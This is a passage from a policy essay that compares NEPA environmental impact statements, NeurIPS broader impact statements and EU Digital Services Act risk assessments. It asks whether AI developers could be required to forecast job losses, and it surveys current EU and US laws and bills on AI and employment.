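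The 2023 amendments also set limits on time and length. An agency has two years to finish a statement and one year for an assessment, though it can extend either deadline in consultation with the applicant. If it misses a deadline, the project's sponsor can ask a court to set a new one. A statement can have at most 150 pages, or 300 for an extraordinarily complex project. Citations and appendices don't count toward the limit, so an agency can comply by moving analysis into the appendices.

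### What the Act does not require

The appeals court sided with the ski resort's opponents, ruling that the Forest Service needed a complete plan for reducing the harm and a worst-case analysis. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned both rulings in 1989. It held that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", so the Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected the entire deer herd to be lost.

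The Court still expected publication to have practical effects. Much of the damage would come from houses and businesses that other people built around the resort, on land the Forest Service did not control. County and state officials could restrict that development, and the statement gave them time to prepare. Similarly, if an AI developer published a forecast of job losses, a labour ministry could expand retraining or unemployment support even if nobody had the power to stop the release.

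The ruling on worst cases is also relevant to AI, where the missing information is often the most important. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body that advises on NEPA, once required agencies to analyse the worst case when they could not get essential information. It dropped the rule in 1986 after critics pointed out that anyone can imagine a worse "worst case" by adding another misfortune. Agencies instead had to summarise the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the possible harm using generally accepted scientific methods. They still had to consider remote but severe harms if evidence supported them. This standard would suit AI better than requiring developers to describe the most alarming scenario they can imagine.

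A second case decided which kinds of harm count. In 1979 one of the two nuclear reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a serious accident while the other was shut down for refuelling. When the owner wanted to restart the undamaged reactor, a residents' group argued that regulators had to study the anxiety and the damage to nearby communities that the restart would cause. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983). It accepted that psychological harm can count, but only if it has a reasonably close causal connection to a change in the physical environment. Warm water flowing into the river was such a change, but the residents' distress came from the risk of another accident, which the Court did not consider a physical change.

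The Court gave the hypothetical example of strict new federal rules that forced many adequate hospitals to close, so that ill people who could no longer afford care suffered badly. NEPA would not require a statement about their suffering, because it would not result from a change in the physical environment. The same reasoning applies to people who lose their jobs to software. The justices thought that whether a technology's gains are worth its risks might be an important public question, but they did not think Congress had passed NEPA to answer it.

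The third limit is how far an agency has to trace a project's effects. The Surface Transportation Board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin, after preparing a statement of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court faulted the Board for not fully analysing the extra drilling at one end of the railway and the extra refining at the other. In May 2025 the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court 8–0. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the Court held that the Board did not have to consider other projects that were separate in time or place, and that courts owe agencies substantial deference. The majority called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", as quoted in Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025).

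Under these rulings, an agency reviewing a new data centre for approval might study its water use and power supply, but would have no duty to study the office jobs lost because of the models running inside.

The outcome in the railway case was predictable. Environmental plaintiffs have lost all eighteen NEPA cases the Supreme Court has decided, according to *Repealing Environmental Law’s Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law*. NEPA gained most of its force in the lower courts, where plaintiffs often won.

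### The rules in late 2026

For more than forty years, the Council on Environmental Quality set detailed rules that every agency had to follow. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 order that gave it this authority. The Council withdrew its rules the next month, and its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the withdrawal final on 8 January 2026. The Council received about 108,000 comments, most of them form letters, and made no changes in response.

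Agencies now rely on the Act and their own procedures, which many rewrote in summer 2025. The Act requires an agency to ask for public comment when it announces that it will prepare a statement. Whether the public can also comment on a draft, as it did on Sandy Butte, depends largely on the agency.

Congress then changed the law again. On 3 December 2026 Trump signed a wider overhaul of federal permits (White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026). The bill, which passed the Senate by 62 votes to 33, limited the scope and length of NEPA reviews and the duration of lawsuits (Geman, *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*, 2026). Opponents of energy projects will have only 150 days to sue, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026). Many environmental groups said the bill would erode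 safeguards, while energy companies and the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, supported it. Its effects will take years to appear, so nearly all the evidence about how well NEPA works concerns the older, stricter system.

### How accurate the predictions were

Agencies have published many environmental impact statements, but few people have gone back to check them. The main American audit is *Forecasts and Environmental Decisionmaking* (1987) by Paul Culhane, Paul Friesema and Janice Beecher. They compared 239 forecasts from a national sample of 29 statements with what happened after each project went ahead. Few forecasts were clearly wrong, but only about three in ten came close to the outcome without some qualification, and many of the others avoided error by being vague.

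The Forest Service wrote that development around the downhill resort proposed for Sandy Butte "would noticeably reduce numbers of deer". That sentence would be true whether a herd of 30,000 shrank by 15 percent, to 25,500, or by half, to 15,000, although the state's businesses would lose millions of dollars more in the second case. Nobody could give the prediction a Brier score, because it contains neither a probability nor a threshold. The 15 percent estimate was easier to check, but the developers never built the resort, so nobody found out whether the Forest Service or the state was closer.

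In an Australian audit published in 1991, Ralf Buckley avoided the problem of vagueness by testing only numerical predictions about important effects. He measured accuracy as the smaller of the predicted and actual figures divided by the larger. If a mine was predicted to produce 100 tonnes of dust and produced 200, the prediction would score 50 percent, as it would if the figures were reversed. Accuracy averaged 44 percent, so predictions were typically wrong by a factor of more than two. Predictions that underestimated the harm were less accurate, averaging 33 percent, compared with 53 percent where the harm was as predicted or milder.

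Buckley could test only a small fraction of Australia's statements, because most projects lacked adequate monitoring data. The projects he couldn't test may have had worse predictions, since a company that doesn't measure its pollution may not have forecast it carefully. Most of the effects he tested were physical quantities, which are easier to predict than employment.

In *Toward a Smarter NEPA* (2002), the legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen argued that the Act's central weakness was the lack of monitoring. Agencies have to predict a project's effects once, when they know least about it, and rarely have to find out whether they were right. They can therefore keep using a method that underestimates damage. They can also avoid a full statement by promising measures that would make the harm insignificant, and often nobody checks whether the measures worked. Karkkainen wanted agencies to monitor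 projects after approval and adjust them if the harm exceeded the forecast.

Data would be easier to get for AI than for wildlife, because the government counts jobs every month and developers record how people use their models. As with robots and trade, it would be harder to determine how much of a change in employment AI had caused.

### Delay, cost and influence

The Council on Environmental Quality reported in 2020 that 1,276 environmental impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took an average of 4.5 years. Inside Energy & Environment's *Amendments to the National Environmental Policy Act* (2023) puts the median at more than three years, which is lower than the average because a few very slow reviews raise the average. Final statements averaged more than 600 pages, according to the Council.

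Lawsuits account for some of this length. In the railway case, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Supreme Court complained that agencies afraid of being sued were writing ever longer statements and taking more time to do it. An agency can lose a case for leaving out an effect but not for including a trivial one, so its lawyers have reason to include everything. The Cato Institute's essay on the case argues that some lower courts had turned a purely procedural duty into a powerful weapon against large projects.

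It is less clear how often this happens than the complaints suggest. John Ruple and Kayla Race estimated that lawsuits challenged only about one in 450 NEPA decisions between 2001 and 2013. But that figure includes minor decisions that nobody would contest, and major projects are much more likely to be challenged. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours faster permits, examined 387 cases that appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won about 80 percent of them, but the cases ended an average of 4.2 years after the environmental review, so opponents can delay a project for a long time even if they lose.

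Some accounts also blame NEPA for delays that had several causes. Lawyers for the mining industry wrote in Bloomberg Law's *Kavanaugh Urges NEPA Course Correction* that NEPA reviews and litigation held up production at Alaska's Kensington gold mine for 17 years. But the best-known lawsuit over that mine, which reached the Supreme Court in 2009, was about waste disposal under the Clean Water Act. Ruple and two colleagues later examined about 41,000 Forest Service decisions and traced much of the delay to short budgets, staff turnover and slow replies from applicants.

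Evidence also suggests that statements improve decisions. In *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), the political scientist Serge Taylor studied the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. He found that NEPA gave the agencies' environmental specialists more influence over plans, especially where outsiders could criticise the analysis and go to court. In 1992 James Watkins, then energy secretary, told Congress "thank God for NEPA", because the review had protected him from pressure to choose the wrong technology for making tritium, a material used in nuclear weapons.

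After the Sandy Butte study came out, the Forest Service, the county and two environmental agencies signed an agreement to reduce the harm, though the appeals court thought the agreement was too vague to guarantee anything. These examples show that a forecast can change a decision even when no rule requires the change. They don't show how often this happens, and outsiders can't count the many changes agencies make before publishing a draft.

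### Applying the model to AI

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) does not cover the release of an AI model. A company can release one without a federal permit, so there is no federal action to review. Even if there were, job losses would not count as environmental effects. To require similar predictions from AI developers, Congress would have to write a new law, and it would first have to decide what in AI development corresponds to the project.

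A dam has a site, a design and an opening date, but a developer may update an AI model every few months, and its customers keep finding new uses for it. If a developer released a new version every three months, eight versions would come out during the two years that NEPA allows for a single statement. If small updates were exempt, the developer could avoid the requirement by dividing a large change into small ones. Suppose the law required a statement for any release likely to eliminate 10,000 jobs. Ten updates that each eliminated 3,000 jobs would eliminate 30,000 in total without any of them needing a statement.

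Federal agencies sometimes write one environmental impact statement for a whole programme of related projects. Under the 2023 amendments to the National Environmental Policy Act, they can rely on it for five years unless there is important new information. Five years is too long for AI. A 2021 statement about language models would have been out of date by the end of 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. Statements at a fixed interval, like the yearly risk assessments that the EU requires from the largest online platforms, would be more workable than a statement for each release.

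NEPA's threshold for requiring a full impact statement would also need to change for AI. An agency that doesn't know whether an effect will be significant has to prepare only the short assessment. A developer could nearly always say that it didn't know how a new model would affect employment, so the same rule would give it an incentive not to find out.

Comparing a release with no release is harder than comparing a resort with an empty mountain, because each developer could argue that customers would otherwise have bought a rival's model. The federal Bureau of Land Management made a similar argument when it leased land for coal mining in Wyoming, claiming that refusing the leases would not reduce emissions because power stations would burn the same amount of coal from elsewhere. In 2017 an appeals court rejected the claim because the agency had no good evidence for it and a smaller supply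 of coal would normally raise prices and reduce demand. Judges might be more deferential today, but the court's reasoning still applies to AI. A developer that claims rivals would supply its customers should have to show how quickly they could do so, at what price and with what quality.

For most releases, the useful comparisons would probably be less drastic. A developer could compare releasing to everyone immediately with waiting six months, or with starting in occupations short of workers. It would also have to consider what people would lose by waiting, as agencies now must under NEPA when they analyse the option of doing nothing. It might weigh cheaper legal advice, for instance, against lost jobs for paralegals.

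A new law would also have to decide who could sue. Under NEPA, plaintiffs generally have to show that the project would harm them, so a hiker who uses a valley can challenge a mine there. A union could make a similar claim about jobs, but so could a rival company that wanted to delay a competitor. If either could stop a release by finding an effect that the developer had overlooked, developers would write statements as long and defensive as the ones the Supreme Court complained about. They could publish short, vague statements if nobody could sue. A law could allow lawsuits only against developers that published nothing or withheld required data, and leave public criticism and later checks to test the quality of the forecast.

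### Algorithmic impact statements

Several scholars have proposed versions of NEPA for software, though mostly for governments that use it rather than companies that build it. In *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing* (2017), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst proposed that police departments publish an "algorithmic impact statement" before they adopt software that predicts crime. A department would compare different systems and designs, as well as the option of using no system, and estimate how much each might discriminate. It would then invite comments and respond to them. Like NEPA, the rule would not dictate the final choice.

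Dillon Reisman, Jason Schultz, Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker extended the idea to all public agencies in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018), written for the AI Now Institute. Agencies would publish a list of the automated systems they used or planned to buy and assess each one for bias and other harms. The public could comment and challenge inadequate assessments. Outside researchers would have continuing access to the systems, providing some of the monitoring that NEPA lacks. Canada adopted a simpler version. Since 2020 its federal departments have had to complete a questionnaire about the risks of an automated decision system before using it, and publish the results.

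These proposals avoid much of the difficulty of defining a project. A police department that buys a system for a particular purpose knows who it will affect, while a developer whose model reaches millions of workplaces knows much less. The proposals also deal mainly with unfair decisions about individuals, such as who is stopped or refused a benefit, which researchers can test for more directly than job losses across an economy.

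Critics doubt that the assessments would measure the right things. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and colleagues argued that an "impact" is whatever the assessor chooses to measure, and may have little to do with the harm people suffer. A developer might report how many minutes its model saves a call-centre worker, while the worker cares about whether she will keep her job. Metcalf and colleagues therefore wanted affected people to help decide what to assess. The newsletter Hyperdimensional has made nearly the opposite complaint, that impact assessments presume harm, though a badly designed form could have both faults.

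Selbst became more cautious about applying the idea to private companies. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), he warned that companies would interpret the requirement in ways that suited them, and that fear of liability would discourage them from looking hard for problems. He still favoured the requirement, partly because the documents would teach regulators how companies build and test their systems. Regulators could learn this even if the forecasts were inaccurate, provided companies recorded what they knew and which alternatives they rejected.

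## What happened when AI researchers and online platforms had to predict their own effects

Experience with two rules gives some idea of whether Selbst's fears were justified. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required researchers to describe the social consequences of every paper. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to report each year on the harm their services might do.

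### The NeurIPS statements

The call for papers required authors to discuss the "ethical aspects and future societal consequences" of their work, both good and bad. This discussion did not count toward the page limit, and researchers submitting purely theoretical papers could write that the question did not apply. Nanayakkara, who studied the results with two colleagues, found the organisers' messages confusing. The organisers said they might reject a paper on ethical grounds, but not solely because of its impact statement.

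*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences, and the shortest read "Not applicable". Researchers effectively opted out in about 10 percent of papers, most often in theory (25 percent) and rarely in applied work (2 percent).

Authors also preferred to discuss benefits. Their statements contained an average of 4.6 positive words and 3.6 negative ones. Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure. An author who mentions a use in hospitals probably means it as a benefit, even without using a positive word, so the real preference for benefits may be stronger.

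In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos examined what AI researchers had predicted about the effects of their work. They read a random sample of 300 statements and sorted the contents by theme. Efficiency came up in 30 percent, bias in 24 percent and privacy in 19 percent. Only 19 statements, or 6.3 percent, mentioned effects on employment. In one of these, about software for planning the work of community health workers, the researchers warned that automated calls and texts might replace some of those workers.

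Only 31 of the 300 statements mentioned when the consequences might arrive, and few of those did more than distinguish immediate effects from long-term ones. Some authors denied that their work could do harm. Such statements are even harder to check than Amodei's warning about unemployment, which included a number and a deadline.

The longest statement, at 4,337 words, accompanied OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. Some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on this analysis, which covered misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, but jobs were not among its main topics. Less than three years later, OpenAI published its ratings of how exposed each occupation was to language models.

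Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault surveyed 50 researchers about broader impact statements for *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (2020). Most had spent less than two hours on their statement, and nearly half had spent less than one. Many did not know how reviewers would judge the statements and wanted examples to follow.

NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after a year. The organisers of the 2021 conference said authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they discussed it. Ashurst and colleagues think hostility to the original rule may also have contributed. The organisers introduced a checklist that covered matters such as whether others could reproduce the results, and included a question on whether authors had discussed any potential negative effects on society. This at least made clear that a list of benefits was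 not enough. But the discussion now counted toward the page limit, and authors could use the extra page they were given for anything they liked.

The episode is good evidence that a short instruction with no standard of quality will produce short, vague answers, but weaker evidence about what an AI developer could do. Sixty-one percent of the papers had only academic authors, and an academic who has proved a theorem about optimisation has no customers or usage data. A developer's economists have both, and can spend months on a forecast.

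### A year under the Digital Services Act

The DSA's strictest rules cover services that at least 10 percent of the EU's population use each month. Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act*, a summary of the law, that the EU's executive, the European Commission, added ChatGPT to the list of these services in August 2026 as a search engine, so OpenAI will have to write these assessments too.

Each year a company on the list must identify and assess its "systemic risks". The Act names four groups of them:

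- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, children, or people's physical and mental wellbeing

The list does not include employment. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes the list as non-exhaustive, so a company could add job losses, but it has little reason to do so.

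The company must consider how the design of its service, such as the software that recommends videos or products, contributes to each risk, and then act to reduce that risk. It must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to the Commission on request, under a provision that *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) reproduces.

The company then pays an outside auditor to check whether it has met its obligations. The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". According to *Doing Audits Right* (2025), the company must correct any shortcomings the auditor finds and describe the corrections in a further report. The assessments and audits eventually become public, although companies may remove confidential passages. Researchers can apply for access to internal data. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual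 turnover.

The Act requires companies to consider foreseeable harm as well as harm that has already happened, and to assess how probable each harm is. They don't have to give the probability as a number or give a date for the harm.

### What the platforms reported

Nineteen services published their first reports in late 2024. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the assessments and audits mostly failed to examine how a platform's design creates risk and gave too little detail about the data and methods behind their conclusions. Outsiders still lacked access to the data they needed to do their own analysis. Albert (2024) noted in *DSA risk assessment reports* that the redactions and the timing of publication had also raised questions.

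Later reports improved somewhat, but the main weakness remained. ECNL (2026), a European civil liberties non-profit, could not tell how companies had judged the severity and likelihood of each risk, and found that many claims lacked data or other evidence. According to EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments*, the reports often ran to more than 100 pages and included some irrelevant measurements.

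TikTok said in its latest report that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, point out that it was unclear whether this was all the AI-generated video on the platform. Without the total, the figure reveals little about how much TikTok missed. TikTok would have labelled about 95 percent of AI-generated videos if there were 80 million, but only about a quarter if there were 300 million.

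The companies did name plausible harms. Child safety dominated the 2026 reports, and most companies now linked generative AI to many kinds of harm instead of treating it as an emerging threat. Snapchat added the recruitment of children into crime. Google added the risks that people thinking about suicide would turn to AI and that users would form unhealthy relationships with chatbots.

A company could name a harm without accepting a share of the responsibility for it. X was under investigation over sexual images that its chatbot, Grok, may have generated without people's consent. Its report acknowledged that AI makes such images cheaper to produce, but treated them mostly as content that people make elsewhere. X had complied with the requirement in a way that suited it, which is close to what Selbst feared.

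Auditors can reject a company's reasoning. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of every visitor, arguing that this would push people toward less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, disagreed and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. The first negative rating evidently hadn't changed the company's mind, which shows that a critical audit has limited force unless a regulator acts on it. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often auditors disagree with the companies that pay them.

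### When the regulator checked

The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA in December 2025, charging X €120 million, partly because X had not given researchers proper access to public data. In May 2026 it issued its second, fining the online marketplace Temu €200 million for a poor risk assessment, the German broadcaster DW reported.

To assess the risk of customers coming across illegal goods on its site, Temu relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about the site itself, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission had an independent organisation buy and test products from Temu. A very high share of the chargers it selected failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained illegal levels of chemicals or had parts that could choke a child. The Commission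 concluded that Temu had "seriously underestimated" how often customers would come across illegal goods.

In July the Commission fined another marketplace, AliExpress, €550 million for inadequately assessing and reducing the risk. CDE Almería's *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros* explains that AliExpress had overestimated how well it detected illegal products. Its assessment contained one numerical indicator, which poorly measured whether banned products stayed off the site. DW reported that AliExpress said it would appeal.

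Two further cases are still open. In November the Commission accused TikTok of drawing users into endless videos about sadness, self-harm and body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reported that TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own assessments but, in the Commission's view, had not analysed them properly. On 3 December the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed how severe or likely scam advertisements were on Facebook and Instagram. Meta can still contest the finding.

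In the two completed cases about risk assessments, the companies had underestimated their risks. Buckley's audit of Australian environmental predictions also found larger errors where the company had underestimated the harm. But the Commission investigates companies it already suspects, so its cases can't show how accurate the assessments are in general.

Checking a forecast of job losses would also be much harder than testing in a laboratory whether a charger is dangerous today, because no laboratory test can show whether an AI model has put bookkeepers out of work.

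### Why the results were so vague

The table compares the conditions under which researchers and companies wrote.

| | NeurIPS statements, 2020 | DSA risk assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Strong on technical methods, doubtful on social effects | Staff who know the service and hold its records |
| Time | Usually less than two hours | A yearly cycle |
| Instructions | Two sentences and some optional guides | A legal list of risks, with detailed guidelines on a few |
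| Outside readers | Peer reviewers, and ethics reviewers if someone raised a concern | A paid auditor, the Commission and campaign groups |
| Data for checking claims | None on social effects | The Commission can demand records, and researchers can apply for data |
| Penalty for poor work | Almost none | Up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover |

The platforms had the advantage in every row of the table, but reviewers still found their documents vague and poorly supported. More time and better information are evidently not enough when the writer doesn't want to be precise. But the comparison can't show which condition matters most, because the two exercises differed in all of them.

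Changes within the DSA are more informative. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting children online, and in 2026 most companies compared their own procedures with them, which they had not done the year before, so detailed instructions changed what companies wrote about. Penalties may have changed how they measure risk. After its fine, Temu promised an analysis specific to its own platform and "reliable metrics" of whether its safeguards work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). Nobody can yet say whether the new analysis will be more accurate.

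Researchers' access to platform data has not yet been fairly tested. The detailed rules that let them apply for internal data took effect only in October 2025, too late to help anyone check the early reports. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*, EU officials expect the resulting research to show which safeguards work.

Neither exercise can settle whether technologists are good forecasters, because neither required a probability and a date. No one can calculate a Brier score for a researcher's statement that a method "could displace jobs" or a platform's rating of a risk as "medium." Critics of a forecasting duty for AI developers can fairly cite both exercises as evidence that companies and researchers will be vague if the rules let them, but not as evidence that developers would fail at making specific, dated forecasts,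 which nobody has required of them.

### Whether writing changes the writer

Supporters of such rules also reply that writing an impact statement can do good even if the statement is poor. A researcher who spends an hour thinking about who might lose out because of her work may choose a different project next time, and the published statement would not show this.

Some evidence suggests that the NeurIPS rule made people think. Three quarters of theory authors wrote a real statement even though they could have opted out. In Abuhamad and Rheault's survey, 16 percent of respondents had sought outside help, and some of those who supported the rule said the thinking was its most valuable part. Most NeurIPS authors discussed benefits or harms to society once they had to, whereas an earlier study of influential machine-learning papers had found that authors hardly ever did.

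It is less clear whether the thinking changed anything. The survey was small, and nobody compared its respondents with similar researchers who didn't have to write a statement. Nanayakkara and colleagues noticed that authors described their work's consequences in retrospect, probably because they wrote the statements after finishing the research. NeurIPS had announced the rule when many projects were well advanced. Nanayakkara and colleagues suggested interviewing researchers later to learn whether the statements influenced their next projects.

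The evidence from companies is discouraging so far. The risk of scam advertisements remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four yearly assessments for Facebook and Instagram, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). If this preliminary finding stands, Meta described the problem each year without learning enough from it. Scam advertisements also bring in revenue, and assessing their risks doesn't remove the incentive to keep running them.

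Such exercises may work better when outsiders criticize them and sue over them. In Serge Taylor's study, this kind of pressure strengthened environmental specialists inside American agencies. NeurIPS authors faced little of it. Platforms' assessments have faced public scrutiny only since late 2024, and the first fine for a poor assessment came in May 2026, so the platforms' risk specialists have had little time to gain similar influence.

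## What current law requires of AI developers and how far it could go

No law in the EU or the United States expressly requires an AI developer to forecast job losses. European law and some US state laws require developers to study the dangers of their models, but those laws focus on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Other state laws deal with job losses, but they require employers to report layoffs they have already decided on.

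### Europe's rules for the largest models

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A systemic risk must arise from a model's most advanced capabilities, have a significant effect on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through the businesses that use the model. The market effect can come from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole".

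No court has settled whether mass unemployment fits this definition. A lawyer could argue that it does, because a model that replaces clerks in thousands of firms does so through its capabilities, and the harm spreads through the developer's customers. A lawyer for the developer would point to the Act's preamble, which gives examples such as major accidents, disinformation and threats to "public and economic security" but does not mention unemployment. In EU policy, economic security usually means protecting supply chains and strategic industries, not wages.

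Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A serious incident involves death, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. Mass redundancies would not normally qualify. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

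A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show they comply. Most leading Western developers signed its safety chapter, though Meta refused. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to society as a whole. The Code's examples include economic security and the concentration of power, but again not unemployment. A conscientious developer would at least consider job losses, but it could decide they are not a systemic risk and not assess them further.

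The Code does require developers to forecast their models' capabilities, though not unemployment. Developers set risk tiers for their models and must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. The AI Office receives the full document, while the public gets a summary at most.

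The Commission could probably extend these duties to large-scale job loss without new legislation, by having it added to the Code's examples at the next revision. Developers might then argue in court that losing a job to a lawful product is not the kind of harm the Act is meant to prevent. That argument would have some force, because EU governments encourage businesses to adopt AI.

### State laws on catastrophes and layoffs

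According to the law firm Alston & Bird, California's frontier-AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. Developers must also report safety incidents to the state. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon, a serious crime by the model, or a loss of control.

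Job losses do not meet this definition, however large, because a lost salary is not damaged property and thousands of separate decisions by employers are not a single incident. A model that eliminated 100,000 jobs paying $60,000 each would cost workers $6 billion a year, six times the threshold for property damage, and still not qualify. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which takes effect in 2027, is also limited to catastrophic harm.

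SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. A law on job forecasts could copy this wording, so that developers would not be penalized for reasonable, good-faith forecasts that turned out to be wrong.

California's law on layoffs, SB 951, applies to employers. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), adds to an existing rule that they must give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. If AI or other automation is a substantial cause of the layoff, the employer must state the type of system, how many jobs the technology will replace, in which occupations and places, and which of the workers' functions it will take over. The notice need not name the product, so a state official could learn that chatbots will replace 60 claims clerks without learning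 which company made the chatbots.

The rule covers layoffs of at least 50 people within 30 days at a site with 75 or more workers. A company that used AI to cut 40 jobs at each of three offices would therefore eliminate 120 jobs without having to report any of them. The drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) includes a much stricter earlier version, which required 90 days' notice once automation displaced 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce and gave those workers the first chance to bid for other jobs at the company.

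Legislators also dropped a rule that would have made employers notify the state when AI led them to stop hiring for an occupation. This was a serious loss, since the payroll studies suggest that AI has so far affected young workers mainly through slower hiring. The state's Employment Development Department must instead report on AI and hiring by January 2028, and may recommend such a rule then. The law's final text sets no starting date, and California laws normally take effect on the following 1 January, though Giella gives the date as July 2027.

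Connecticut passed a law this year, effective in October, that requires employers to disclose in layoff notices whether AI or other technological change played a part. New York asks employers a similar question through a checkbox on a form, but so far no notices have cited AI. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer who runs Guardian HR, told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". Workers may not know the cause either. According to the National Law Review, Gallup found in June that only 1 percent of laid-off workers named AI as the main reason, though it cautioned that AI can also prompt wider reorganisations that nobody labels as automation.

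### Bills before Congress

GovAI counted six bills on AI and labour up to March 2026, meant mainly to improve data on AI's effects or to support training. It warned that governments could waste resources by overreacting to fears of job loss, or leave workers without support by preparing too little. It recommended better measurement, stronger unemployment insurance, and policies that governments can expand as the effects grow, none of which depends on forecasts from developers.

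The Workforce Transparency Act, which the Office of Senator Mark Warner announced in April 2026, comes closest to requiring developers to share usage data, but it makes sharing voluntary. Developers and their business customers "may" send the Department of Labor totals showing how people use AI for broad activities such as writing or coding, by region, adult age group and period. The data must be at least 91 days old. The bill's list of data does not include whether AI automated a task or assisted with it, although that distinction helped economists find where young workers were faring worse.

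The department would publish combined totals without revealing which company supplied what. This protects trade secrets but prevents outsiders from checking one developer's figures against another's. Federal agencies also could not draw an "adverse inference" against a company that declined to take part. In theory, companies disclose voluntarily partly because others may take silence as a sign that they have something to hide. The bill would weaken that pressure, at least from the government.

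One developer's absence could badly distort the totals. Suppose three developers handle equal amounts of traffic, and coding makes up 20 percent of the first's, 30 percent of the second's and 70 percent of the third's. The average is 40 percent, but it falls to 25 percent if the third developer stays out. The Conference Board's *The Department of Labor and AI Data Sharing* raised the same concern, that firms with the most sensitive effects on their workforce might be the ones to decline the voluntary agreements the department was already seeking with technology and Fortune 500 companies.

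The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), from Senators Hawley and Warner, would make reporting mandatory, but only for employers. Every quarter, public companies and federal agencies would report how many people they had laid off or hired substantially because of AI, how many they were retraining, and how many recently occupied posts they had decided not to fill. The Secretary of Labor could extend the rule to large private companies. Counting unfilled posts would capture some of the slowdown in hiring that California's law misses, but a firm that created fewer trainee posts each year might still have nothing to report. The bill covers only changes that have already happened and does not require forecasts.

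Another Senate bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would add questions about AI to federal surveys, encourage companies to share data, and make employers disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). A broader federal bill would also make employers estimate what percentage of the job losses AI had caused. It would protect employers whose estimates were reasonable and made in good faith, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*. That protection is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but employers would still only be estimating what caused the job losses, not forecasting future ones.

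The bills that bind developers mostly concern safety. In September 2026, Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford introduced a transparency bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). The four senators had earlier written to companies about system cards, calling them the closest thing AI has to nutrition labels. According to Senator Britt's office, that letter asked companies to keep disclosing developments that affect security and user safety.

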